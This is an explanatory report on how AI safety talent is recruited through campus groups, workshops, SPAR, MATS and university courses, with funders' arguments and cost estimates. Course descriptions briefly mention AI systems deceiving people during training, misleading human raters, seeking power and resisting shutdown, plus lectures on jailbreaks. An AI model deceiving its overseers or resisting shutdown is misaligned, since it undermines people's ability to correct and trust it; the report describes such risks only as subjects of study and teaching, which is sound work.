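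Few students remain active after the course. Yixiong and Parv estimated that fewer than 20% of Georgia Tech's fellows become engaged members, which implies fewer than 26 from that year's cohorts. But more than 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members had taken the course.

### Picking out the most promising students

At Stanford, students would become "Core Members" if they finished the reading group, remained interested and seemed promising to the organisers. From then on, Mukobi wrote, "we are going to do everything we can to get you an impactful job". Core Members would talk one-to-one with an organiser or a professional every week, fortnight or month. They would also meet weekly to work side by side and tell the group what they planned to get done. Retreats, workshops and dinners with important guests would be by invitation only.

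Mukobi did not define what made a student promising, but he wanted people who were reasonably altruistic and responsible and who cared about safety. Otherwise, the group might train people who went on to make AI more powerful. He argued that the plan would be worthwhile even if it produced as many of these "capabilities" researchers as safety researchers. Industry already employed so many capabilities researchers that one more would rarely speed up progress, while one more person could make a large difference in a small field like alignment. This argument weakens as the safety field grows and its easier problems run out.

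Georgia Tech's organisers have moved further towards selecting and investing in individuals. In their *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* (2026), they reported placing more than 15 members in AI safety roles in what they called "an outlier year". They advised other groups to look for talent during the fellowship and have knowledgeable organisers spend a lot of time with the best people, and thought groups probably neglected one-to-one conversations more than any other tool. These conversations let an organiser find out what is holding a student back, such as missing skills or a lack of confidence. They also give the organiser, a student of the same age or only a few years older, considerable influence over who gets help. Some people within EA have complained about pressure in these conversations and at retreats.

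### Expenses-paid workshops

Students can also spend a weekend off campus at one of the Global Challenges Project's three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity (the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks). According to the project's *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*, 20 to 35 people typically attend, and a $35 ticket covers meals and accommodation. The organisers also pay for travel for some students who could not otherwise come. The project planned six workshops for 2025, in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley.

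The application takes 15 to 30 minutes, and the project's staff choose who comes. They look for adult students who have already shown some interest, including those who are unsure how much these risks matter. All participants receive reading to do beforehand. The weekend combines introductions to both subjects with career advice and time with professionals. In *Apply for Global Challenges Project’s fall workshop in Boston by Sep 8*, a student in the EA group at Williams College recommends the workshops and recalls that four experts presented their research and then stayed for hours to chat.

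An earlier advertisement, Global Challenges Project's *Existential Risk Workshop*, invited "students interested in effective altruism" to a free weekend in Berkeley over the Thanksgiving break. By 2025, the workshops were for students interested in AI safety and biosecurity, and EA was only one topic they might discuss with each other. Like the campus groups, the workshops have moved away from the EA label.

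A student can go quickly from learning about AI safety to recruiting for it. Jason Chin, for example, first encountered EA and AI safety in summer 2025, attended the Boston workshop that October and founded the Virginia AI Security Initiative during that academic year, Chin's last at the University of Virginia. By July 2026, Chin and Rodskog were co-leading the effort to start groups at other universities. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) explains that they use a short call to judge possible founders on commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety, initiative and free time.

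Kairos has since taken over the workshops. Topaz wrote that they cost about as much per participant as SPAR, Kairos' remote research programme, and were especially useful for people who were not technical researchers. Kairos later called short, in-person workshops the best way it knew to get people who had already heard of AI safety to switch to working on it full-time. It expected to run six between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people. Kairos was judging its own programme, but it could compare the workshops with others it runs, and it acted on its judgement by deciding to hire a dedicated workshops team.

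### Research projects, SPAR and MATS

Students who want to become researchers need something to show employers, and campus groups can supply only some of it. In spring 2025, more than 30 Georgia Tech students responded to the group's call for researchers, and six projects were under way that summer. University faculty supervised the projects, and experienced organisers acted as research managers. Another eight students joined groups that worked through ARENA, a training course for alignment research engineers. Most of them planned to work full-time on AI safety after graduating.

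Some groups prepare members for the competitive programmes that come next. Durham AI Safety's *Our Programs* offers help with applying to them. At Columbia, Emilio Barkett described the student group's research fellowship as an "initial launching pad" for MATS and similar programmes, because major AI labs usually expect recruits to have completed at least one.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is often the easier next step because students can do it during term. Student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford started it, and Kairos now runs it. Participants work remotely for three months, 5 to 20 hours a week, on a project led by a more experienced researcher. In spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from organisations including Google DeepMind, the RAND think tank and the UK AI Security Institute. The mentors read the applications, and many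 successful applicants have had no research experience. The programme ends with a demonstration day attended by leading AI safety organisations, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*.

SPAR has grown quickly. It had 309 participants in autumn 2025. In 2026, Kairos received 6,000 applications for one round and expected to accept well over 500 people.

MATS is a full-time programme that trains researchers in AI alignment, security and governance. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered ten weeks in Berkeley or London with a stipend of $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing power, and free housing, meals and travel. More than 80% of fellows stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. A typical cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to an analysis of MATS admissions. Until summer 2026, each research stream reviewed its own applications, but MATS has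 now centralised the process.

MATS reports that 80% of those who completed the programme before 2025 now work in AI safety or security. This is far higher than the share of Georgia Tech fellows who even become active members, but MATS chooses people who have already shown they can do research, and many never belonged to a student group. So multiplying the rates at each step would not give a new member's chance of getting such a job.

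Kairos has tried to count the former participants in its programmes who now work full-time in AI safety. It used an AI agent to search for them, and staff then checked each name. They found around 80 at organisations they considered part of the field's core, which Kairos called a conservative count. SPAR alone took almost four times that number in a single round, so most participants are not among the 80, although many recent participants are still studying.

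Organisers disagree about how long it takes students to start working in the field. Chin and Rodskog write that the best people often go from "vaguely interested student" to full-time employee in 6 to 12 months. An organiser at the University of Chicago, replying to Yixiong and Parv, thought a first-year student with no research experience would probably need at least three years to reach a good research organisation. The estimates differ partly because they concern different kinds of student. The most impatient students also save time by leaving university, as three had done at Chicago.

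### What students hear in Virginia and Pennsylvania

The Virginia AI Security Initiative warns on its website that advanced AI could arrive sooner than people expect, and promises members "clear pathways" to mentors and to careers in technical alignment and AI policy. Members will hear about different ways to work on AI risk, but the group has already decided that AI risk is the problem to work on.

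EA groups start a step earlier, by asking which problem to work on. In April 2026, 34th Street Magazine described the first general meeting of Pennsylvania's revived club, where students talked about their career plans and Hazem Hassan explained EA. He began with the premises that one should do the most good for the most people and that everyone counts equally, wherever they live. He then argued that feelings are an unreliable guide to doing good. Someone who accepts these ideas could still choose to work on malaria, farm animals or AI.

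Hassan's own plans have nevertheless shifted towards AI. He had intended to become an entrepreneur, donate his income and perhaps enter politics. Then he read a paper in which even sceptical forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 7.6%, with catastrophe defined as including the death of more than half of humanity or a collapse in average happiness worldwide. He now thinks that if the danger is so large and so close, there is little excuse for any other career. Pennsylvania students who want to study AI safety without the philosophy have fewer options, since Chin and Rodskog list the university among those without an AI safety group.

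The two kinds of group also seem to attract different people, though most of the evidence is organisers' impressions. Mukobi thought that aspects of EA put off many students suited to alignment work, and the presence of strangers at Stanford's dinners supports his view. AI safety groups draw particularly on computer science students, but many also offer a policy course, as Virginia's does. At Yale, students who care about AI can choose between three clubs, according to the Yale Daily News. The alignment club studies long-term and catastrophic risks, another builds technical projects, and a third focuses on ethics and governance and caters especially to students without a technical background. The ethics and governance club admitted more than 40 fellows in autumn 2025, while the alignment club admitted 25.

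Some people still help run both EA and AI safety groups. Chin, for example, also played a small part in reviving the University of Virginia's EA group.

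## AI safety courses at leading universities

Students who want more than a club's reading group can take a course in AI safety, sometimes for credit. The readings depend largely on who designed the course. Nonprofits write syllabuses for student groups, and students at Stanford have taught a for-credit seminar. Professors and postdoctoral researchers also teach regular university courses, some of which spend much more time on today's AI systems.

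### The AI Safety Fundamentals syllabus

Several student groups have taken their readings from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that Richard Ngo designed for the EA group in Cambridge, England. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI whose skills carry over to many kinds of task.) The Anchorage Daily News described the curriculum as the work of an OpenAI employee. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), Ngo wrote that the latest round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators around the world. Facilitators in the next round would each receive $1,000 for eight weeks' work, or $42 to $63 an hour.

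In late 2022, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* began with the reasons for fearing advanced AI, then covered technical remedies. Groups of four to six met for 90 minutes a week, after about two hours of preparation.

The first week's readings argue that machine learning may be heading towards AGI. One, by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, summarises a forecast that within four decades it will probably be feasible to train neural networks as large as human brains to do highly important work. In the second week, students learn why such a system might pursue the wrong goal. Its designers might reward the wrong thing, as in Karnofsky's Atari example. Even if they reward the right thing, the system might learn to pursue a different goal, much as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes but left them caring about other things. In a chapter of *Superintelligence*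 (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also argues that almost any goal would give an AGI a reason to seek power. The third week covers how this could end in catastrophe, suddenly or gradually, and why a system might deceive people during training.

The next three weeks are about research. Students read about training AI on human feedback, which can reward a model for misleading the people who rate it. They then study ways to break hard tasks into parts that people can check, including a method in which two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Another week covers interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. The last week of readings covers the mathematical theory of agents, AI governance and careers, and students finish with a project of at least ten hours.

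These seven weeks contain about 35 core readings. None is mainly about discrimination, surveillance or labour, and none is about law. Two cover governance, although students who wanted more could take a parallel governance course. No core reading argues that fear of an AI catastrophe is misplaced. Students do read about disagreements within the field and problems with its methods, such as a weakness researchers found in the debate method. The discussion prompts also include the question of how the prediction that AGI will transform the world could be wrong, but without a sceptical text, groups had to come up with the objections themselves.

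In 2021, a former participant pointed out that all of the course's required readings on goals now assumed that AGI would have large-scale goals of its own. The participant had shared that assumption until learning from an earlier version of the course that it was open to doubt. Ngo agreed and added part of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that examined the question. By late 2022, the report had become optional reading.

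### BlueDot Impact and the Center for AI Safety

The team behind the course had become a new organisation, BlueDot Impact, by the February 2023 round, according to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment*. AI Safety Fundamentals told applicants to a five-day version, *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, that the course did not cover "all possible AI risks and ethical concerns" and dealt mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems.

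Most people now start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, which takes 25 hours in online groups of about eight. BlueDot Impact lists loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse under the heading "Pathways to Harm". Including authoritarianism brings the course a little closer to the concerns of AI ethics, but discrimination and labour do not appear in the outline. The course now has a lesson called "Examining the objections", but it comes near the end of the fourth of five units, after a unit on how AI could cause disaster.

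BlueDot Impact's more specialised courses give students more practice in doubting what they read. The readings in *Unit 3* of its technical course include an analysis of whether AI models that resist being shut down are trying to preserve themselves or have merely received ambiguous instructions. In *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, a governance lesson, students compare OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model with an outside investigation of the July 2026 break-in, and look for what the company emphasised, buried and left out. This is good training in scepticism towards AI companies, but asking whether catastrophic risk deserves so much attention is a different exercise.

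BlueDot Impact also has an interest in what its students do next. *Technical AI Safety* describes the organisation as running "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Its staff look for promising participants, introduce them to hiring managers and award small grants to some who want to start projects. The last unit of both main courses helps students choose an area and start contributing. BlueDot has trained 12,000 people and charges them nothing. Donors cover the cost, and it has raised $71 million.

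Student groups can use this material unchanged or adapt it. TAISI (2025), the student AI safety group in Toronto, told its members that its curriculum was almost a copy of BlueDot's earlier alignment course. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) keeps the old name but adds a week on governance and liability, including tort law (the law on compensation for harm) and American export controls. Its topics also include bioterrorism and cyberwarfare.

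The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, offers a textbook and online course as an alternative, which it announced in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). The center argues that safety is more than a machine learning problem, and the book draws on several disciplines. Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, wrote it for readers without a technical background. Despite the word "ethics" in its title, the textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, opens with catastrophic risks, which it divides into malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI.

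The center has also marketed the book to academics. Smith (2025) wrote in *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, a message to a mailing list on social choice and AI, that the book was free online and that more than 500 students had already studied it through the center's own course. Professors who use the book keep control of their teaching but adopt Hendrycks's view of which risks to prioritize.

### Stanford, from human extinction to computer science

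Paul Edwards and Steve Luby planned their first-year class on preventing human extinction in 2018, before Open Philanthropy's first grant for it. The class covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Edwards expected students to worry most about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, which he told the Anchorage Daily News were "ultraserious" problems. He soon found that some were more interested in the possibility that AI would become as smart as humans and destroy humanity.

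Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University* (2019) records the first grant, $250,000 for student education about global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* (2021) lists another $1.5 million over two years, which Luby and Edwards planned to spend on student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and support for faculty. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative general support* later added $630,000, for a total of $2.38 million. Claire Zabel, who investigated the first two grants, later helped launch the fellowships for student organisers. The donors expanded a course that two professors had already designed, and built a programme of research and career support around it.

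The two professors came to different views about AI. Luby found the arguments persuasive and rearranged the AI lessons to help students see the danger as imminent. In 2023, Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, though ChatGPT had led him to conclude there should be room to study AI safety.

The initiative also sponsored Stanford AI Alignment, whose members taught the student-led seminar for credit in 2022–23. In seminars like this, students teach in place of professors, and donor-funded organisations supply ready-made materials such as Ngo's syllabus. In 2023, Stanford AI Alignment chose to stop giving away copies of *Superintelligence* after the publication of a decades-old message in which Bostrom called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur.

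In 2023, Edwards said that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment in the computer science department as "a regular Stanford class", not one run by students or outside experts. CS120, Introduction to AI Safety, fits that description. According to Stanford, Max Lamparth created and teaches the course. He is a postdoctoral fellow who studies how to make AI systems more robust and easier to understand.

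CS120 has little in common with Ngo's syllabus. For autumn 2025, Stanford (2025) scheduled 18 lectures, mostly on the weaknesses of current systems and how to test for them. Two OpenAI employees spoke about AI and mental health, and other guests covered jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) and the mathematics of combining people's preferences. Lamparth gave a lecture called "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype". Judging by their titles, only two lectures were clearly about more advanced AI, one on whether an intelligent system would want anything and the other on how people could supervise it. The previous year's course also included a guest lecture on AI ethics and one on the problems of treating AI as if it were human (Stanford, 2024).

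CS120's readings are mainly technical papers, so it is not a course in law or social science either. Anka Reuel, who lectured on technical governance in 2024, is on the teaching staff of a separate AI governance course at Stanford. There is no sign that an outside donor paid for CS120. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University AI alignment research Barrett and Viteri* lists $153,820 for research by Clark Barrett, the professor whose group Lamparth works in, but that money was not for teaching.

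### Harvard and MIT

Harvard's first AI safety course, a graduate course taught by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, ran in autumn 2025. Barak also works at OpenAI. In *CS 2881R*, Barak (2025) disclosed this as a possible conflict of interest and told students whom to contact if it bothered them. Like the nonprofits that teach AI safety, he evidently hoped his students would join the field. He wrote that he would see the course as "a great success" if its students went on to work in AI safety, whether for universities, governments or OpenAI's competitors.

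While planning the course, Barak wrote in *Call for suggestions* that he wanted to cover bias, surveillance, misuse, arms races and loss of control, and to learn from fields such as aviation and drug safety. Most of this made it into the course in some form, though bias did not get its own session. The 13 sessions included one on military AI and surveillance, one on economic effects, and one on emotional reliance and persuasion that also covered regulation.

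Eight of the ten guest speakers named in Barak's syllabus worked at AI companies: four at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. The other two came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, both of which study how AI systems might deceive the people overseeing them. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak explained that OpenAI colleagues were more likely to accept his invitations and that he had a better idea of which ones would suit the course. OpenAI's chief economist gave the lecture on AI and jobs.

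Three of Ngo's core readings reappear on Barak's list, all technical work on how models learn from rewards or human feedback. Both courses also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, but assign different readings on it. The preparatory reading for Barak's students included a piece on "intelligence explosions" that William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, co-wrote. The further readings include Julian Schrittwieser's *The Case Against the Singularity* (2020), one of the few sceptical entries. The next entry is a 2025 essay in which Schrittwieser complains that people keep failing to understand how fast AI is improving.

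In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, head teaching assistant Rinberg reported that 274 people filled in the interest form. Applicants then had to reproduce a published experiment on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave more widely. One successful applicant, Jay, already helped run Harvard's student AI safety group. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, Jay hoped to get a fuller view of AI safety, including any important dangers missed so far.

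Students generally liked the course, but some wanted more time to question the speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims in safety research, according to 21 responses to an anonymous form, which Rinberg summarised with ChatGPT. A few also felt that recording the sessions made people less candid.

The biologist Kevin Esvelt and the journalist Michael Specter teach MIT's *Safeguarding the Future*, which resembles Edwards and Luby's class more than Barak's. It has sessions on nuclear war, engineered pandemics, energy and mental illness, and in 2025 one of its 14 sessions was on "transformative AI". Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy was the guest that week. The six required readings for that session include essays by Karnofsky and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as well as Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which was also a core reading in Ngo's course. All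 six treat AI as something that could transform or endanger the whole world.

On AI risk, students in the MIT course read mostly the same authors as a student group would, but the rest of the course gives them other material to compare those authors with. A separate session on surveillance and tyranny has five required readings, including one by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Early in the term, another guest argued that people have gained control over their lives throughout history, disagreeing with the many writers who feared they would lose it.

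| Course | Future or catastrophic AI risk | Present harms | Law and social science | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, 2022 | The reason for the whole course | No core reading | Two core readings on governance | Donors |
| BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, 2026 | Most of the course | Authoritarianism, as a future danger | Competition between companies and states | Donors |
| Stanford CS120, 2025 | 2 of 18 lectures | Mental health, fairness and flawed data | Social choice and some governance | No outside funder listed |
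| Harvard CS 2881R, 2025 | 3 of 13 sessions | 4 of 13 sessions | Economics and regulation | Barak reimbursed project costs; no outside funder listed |
| MIT *Safeguarding the Future*, 2025 | 1 of 14 sessions | 1 session on surveillance | Nuclear strategy, institutions and happiness | No outside funder listed |

The session counts are based on titles and are approximate. Much of the technical material could also fit in either column, because a method for preventing jailbreaks today might help control a more dangerous system later.

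### Who assigns the critics

University courses cover more subjects than the outside curricula, but they do not always include more critics. Neither Ngo's core list nor the required readings for MIT's session on AI contains an argument that catastrophic risk is overblown, and Harvard's list has little of this kind besides Schrittwieser's older essay. Stanford's CS120 made more of an effort. Its website told students that white men in rich countries had written much of the literature on existential risk, and that the staff had deliberately chosen work from a broader range of scholars. One guest in 2025 was Deb Raji of Berkeley, who studies how outsiders can audit AI systems.

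Some teachers make disagreement part of the course. In Princeton's *COS 598A*, a class on AI safety and alignment, one student presents a research paper, then two others criticise it and two defend it. These debates count for 35% of the grade. Students therefore have to find fault with safety research even if the reading list includes no sceptics, but they debate one paper at a time and may not question the field's wider assumptions.

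In the social sciences, *The Political Economy of AI*, a draft syllabus for master's students in international policy, presents the case for imminent, radical change as one of several positions from the first class onwards. Students begin with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates rapidly. In the same week they read Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which rejects that picture, and an article that treats large AI models as cultural and social technologies. *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023) describes a course intended as an alternative to the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, combining AI safety with philosophy and the study of science and technology in society.

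University teachers sometimes depend on outside help too, though usually less than BlueDot does. Barak offered each group about $50 for a small project and $500 for the final one, and most students spent much less. In *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* at the University of California, San Diego, Wang (2025) thanked the AI company Thinking Machines for giving students access to its model-training service and stated that sponsors had no influence on content or grades.

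Coefficient Giving may soon become more involved in these courses. Replying to Rinberg's account, one of its grantmakers invited faculty and graduate students at other research universities to run versions of the Harvard seminar, and offered possible help with administrative costs. In the same discussion, one reader worried that a course so close to OpenAI would dismiss the danger of self-improving AI. Another was more concerned that the people most worried about AI rarely get to teach such courses, because few of them make careers in university computer science departments.

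## The case made by funders and organisers

Asya Bergal argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that recruiting people to work on AI safety can do more good than research. For example, someone in the field could spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to join permanently. If that works, the field gets almost two careers instead of one. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving funds recruitment and training, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

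Supporters of campus groups want to reach people who have not yet chosen a career. They believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly soon, and that too few people are trying to prevent one. They also believe that a good student group can change several members' career plans for little more than the cost of an organiser's time.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses BlueDot Impact to illustrate how large the effect might be. Nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time AI safety jobs. If the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot's seven staff have added the equivalent of almost 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

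### Why students, if time is short?

Coefficient Giving thinks there may be only a few years left to prepare for transformative AI. That makes undergraduates an odd choice of recruit, as some organisers have themselves concluded. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advises university groups to prioritise graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. One reader of Bergal's essay guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at AI research, and so would already be moving money away from the earliest stages of recruitment.

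Others in that discussion disagreed. One had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, and thought the objection had some force only for schoolchildren. Another argued that most of the field's effect comes from helping people understand AI and its dangers, so a recruit who never became a good researcher could still be valuable.

When Kairos started in 2024, it considered moving away from early-career people because it estimated that its most promising participants would need one to three years to start having an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, but only for roughly the top 30% of its campus organisers and the top 10% of participants in SPAR, its research programme. Kairos thinks the main reason is that people feel more urgency, and some now drop out of university to start work. So part of the time saved is time they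 would have spent on their education.

The argument also requires that outreach can change people's careers. Bergal rejects the objection that careers depend too much on chance for that, citing several personal stories and a 2023 survey in which people in the field named university groups more often than any other influence. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance when he was at Cambridge. He credits the university's EA group with making him wonder whether he should do something about AI safety, but he also credits a careers call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, recalls that students in Harvard's AI safety group kept prompting him to apply for things and seemed to believe in him.

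Bergal admits partly cherry-picking these stories, but they show how a group might change a career. In both cases the group gave a student friends who took the subject seriously, and in Wu's case it also provided persistent encouragement.

### Recruiting without the philosophy

Zabel thought that recruiting for AI safety through EA's philosophy was "overly conjunctive", meaning that it worked only on people who accepted every step. If half of an audience agrees that one should try to do the most good, half of those accept longtermism, and half of the remainder come to fear AI, only one student in eight is left. A group that starts with the danger from AI can recruit people who would have dropped out at the earlier steps.

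Bergal and Zabel argued that people don't need philosophy to want to prevent human extinction, citing the huge number of fantasy and science-fiction stories about preventing it. They had also seen global health and farm animal welfare attract many valuable people who were not especially committed to EA.

Their other reasons were more practical. Groups seemed to do best when the organisers knew and cared about the subject, so it made sense to let them choose it. Zabel also thought donors had plenty of money for long-term causes, too few people to spend it on, and perhaps little time to spend it usefully. Under those conditions, EA's well-known focus on comparing the cost-effectiveness of charities was not always the best way to introduce the work.

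According to *AI safety university groups*, which drew on several groups' results from the previous semester, a reading group could attract dozens of students, many of whom a general EA group would not have reached. Bergal now thinks people more commonly encounter AI safety directly, whereas before 2023 many more came to it through EA.

EA still recruits for itself. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) deliberately put growth aside in 2024, then made it central to its plans for 2025 and 2026, as it explained in *Stewardship*. Its growth in 2025 was at least double the target of 7.5% to 10%, according to its *Building sustainable momentum*.

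Dropping the philosophy has a drawback for the funders, however. Students who sit through weeks of discussion about doing the most good have shown some commitment to it, and Zabel wanted organisers who were emotionally committed to the funder's goals. An AI safety group will also attract people interested mainly in the technology, so it needs another way to tell which members care about preventing a catastrophe.

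### What a pay rise buys

In 2022, Zabel defended higher pay for organisers with a hypothetical example in which raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour makes a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average. Leaving aside the other risks, Zabel was "pretty confident" that this would be worth the money, because an average group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. Open Philanthropy did not publish the estimates behind this judgement. It called them rough and partly sensitive.

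Suppose, for illustration, that the organiser works 300 hours a year, a very strong group has four strong members and an average group has two. The rise costs 300 × $15, or $4,500. It produces an average of 0.05 × 2, or 0.1, extra strong members, so each one costs $45,000.

| Assumption changed | Extra pay | Extra strong members | Cost per extra member |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,500 | 0.1 | $45,000 |
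| Ten strong members in a very strong group, four in an average one | $4,500 | 0.3 | $15,000 |
| Half of the extra members would have joined the field anyway | $4,500 | 0.05 | $90,000 |
| Three organisers get the rise, with the same effect on the group | $13,500 | 0.1 | $135,000 |
| The chance of a very strong group rises by 1 point, not 5 | $4,500 | 0.02 | $225,000 |

Kairos pays its generalist staff at least $105,000 a year, so $45,000 is about five months of that salary. If one in four strong members takes a job in AI safety, each additional career costs $180,000, which is less than two years' pay. A funder who thinks good people are much scarcer than money could reasonably accept that price. But if the chance rises by only 1 percentage point and half of the extra members would have come anyway, the cost per career reaches $1.8 million, or about 17 years' pay.

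The 5 points therefore matter a great deal, and Zabel chose that number as an example. Zabel was unsure that higher pay would have such an effect, but thought the experiment was worth trying for a few years.

The calculation also leaves out students who are put off by the pay. If one group in five would have been very strong without the rise, the average group would have 2.4 strong members without it and 2.5 with it. That gain would disappear if the organisers' pay drove away one strong member in 25.

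In December 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that it would stop paying stipends to undergraduate organisers. It still thought the stipends provided meaningful value, but they looked odd, and it wanted to spend its "weirdness points" wisely. Organisers already had to explain unusual ideas, and it thought this would be easier if they did not also have to defend their pay. It continued to fund food and retreats, where it thought the benefits compared better with the costs.

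Habryka, of Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this was a mistake. He argued that if paying organisers was cost-effective, giving it up to look frugal wasted money, and an EA group would have to explain why its funder had ignored the principle the group was trying to teach. Another reader replied that paid organisers are not more cost-effective than volunteers just because they do more work, particularly when their main job is to persuade other students to be altruistic. The second argument is stronger for recruitment, because students' reactions to the pay affect whether they join, and a funder has to count that effect.

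### The risks the funders named

When Bergal and Zabel launched the programme, they said they worried that generous pay might attract organisers who only pretended to share Open Philanthropy's goals. But the staff had also heard many stories of promising people discouraged by low pay, some of whom chose other work. They hoped careful selection would keep out most of the pretenders.

Selection was also supposed to keep out poor organisers, who might put off the students the field most wanted. Bergal advised groups to aim for a small core of members who had good discussions, rather than put most of their effort into attracting more people. Bergal still thought outreach deserved substantial time, especially at the start of the year.

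Zabel wrote in 2022 that Open Philanthropy would rather explain its unconventional choices than avoid good decisions "out of fear of social censure". The end of undergraduate stipends two years later was therefore a change of approach, although Open Philanthropy still called the work of student groups "extremely impactful".

Zabel also worried that Open Philanthropy would decide slowly and give organisers too little help, and had no great answer except confidence in the team. The worry was well founded, since Open Philanthropy later handed the groups to Kairos partly because organisers needed more active support.

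Bergal thought Open Philanthropy's standards for funding organisers could be too high or too low. If a bad organiser does little lasting damage, it should have funded more people. But weaker recruits might also make the community less attractive to the most capable people and damage the trust that helped its members work together.

80,000 Hours leans towards the view that few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, and that even a mediocre introduction often makes people curious. It concedes that people who never get involved are hard to survey. Since those are the people who could say whether a student group put them off, the evidence for this view is thin.

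The 2022 list did not include the risk that recruits would help make AI more powerful. In 2026, a reader asked Kairos how it would prevent this. A campus organiser replied that Kairos selects people who care about the outcome. Like Mukobi at Stanford, the organiser thought that training one researcher who made AI more capable for every one who made it safer would probably still be worthwhile, and believed that Kairos did much better than that. The reader was not satisfied, and gave a hypothetical case in which AI progress at its current speed needs nine researchers making AI more capable for every safety researcher. Training one of each might then speed up progress, because safety researchers are scarcer and their number would grow by a larger proportion. The reader wanted a programme that encourages people to leave their jobs if they conclude that they are making things worse.

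Bergal's 2026 essay adds "empowering individuals who ultimately make the ecosystem worse" to the possible harms. Bergal counts Sam Bankman-Fried's actions among the substantial harms of past work on catastrophic risks, but still guesses that it has done much more good than harm. Bergal acknowledges that others disagree but mostly does not address their arguments.

### Is AI safety still neglected?

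Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* still says that relatively few people work on these risks and that they receive relatively little funding. This was clearly true of AI in 2016. It is harder to judge now, because AI safety is becoming a mainstream issue, according to Kairos and Constellation's *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*.

The number of people working on AI safety has grown. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalent workers, up from 400 in 2022. He counted staff at organisations he could identify, so he missed many academics, as one reader objected. He also included some organisations that work more broadly on AI ethics and governance, but his total is probably still too low. If nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's former students really have full-time AI safety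 jobs, they would make up almost all of his total, unless BlueDot defines those jobs more loosely.

Money for AI safety is no longer scarce. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Coefficient Giving said it expected to distribute around $1 billion for AI work that year from Good Ventures alone, and that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Coefficient Giving judges neglectedness by how little philanthropic money a problem attracts, and by that test AI safety has become much less neglected. It is arguably still neglected compared with the AI industry, which 80,000 Hours says is growing faster in both money and staff.

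Students are also easier to interest than they used to be. SPAR received 6,000 applications for one round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos thought many of the additional applications were weaker, although the number of good ones had risen too. A group that mainly tells students AI might be dangerous has less to offer than it did in 2022.

Bergal nevertheless calls university groups and workshops for young people "extremely neglected" relative to what they have achieved. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative calculates that even at the top 30 American universities, some 200,000 students have no AI safety group on their campus. But whether those students are a missed opportunity depends on what kind of worker the field now needs.

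The AI safety field no longer needs researchers as badly as it did. Kairos and Constellation expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, compared with about 300 in other programmes. They thought the benefit of adding researchers was shrinking, especially outside the top 10%. Employers told them that a research vacancy often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a generalist might attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who met the basic requirements.

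This weakens the case for campus groups as they currently operate, because even among Kairos's organisers the vast majority want to become researchers. The groups give students practice in running something, and leading a strong one is a typical way to become a generalist. But Kairos and Constellation estimated that Kairos's programme for organisers and a few places on another fellowship together produced only five to ten generalists a year who found jobs building the field.

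Some readers doubt that the shortage is mainly of willing people. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because it had too few applications. A reader who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for another funder complained that EA organisations beg for staff and then reject thousands of bright applicants, and said he had stopped urging his friends to apply. A manager at Coefficient Giving replied that it hires some people straight from university, but can take only a limited number until it finds more experienced managers to supervise them.

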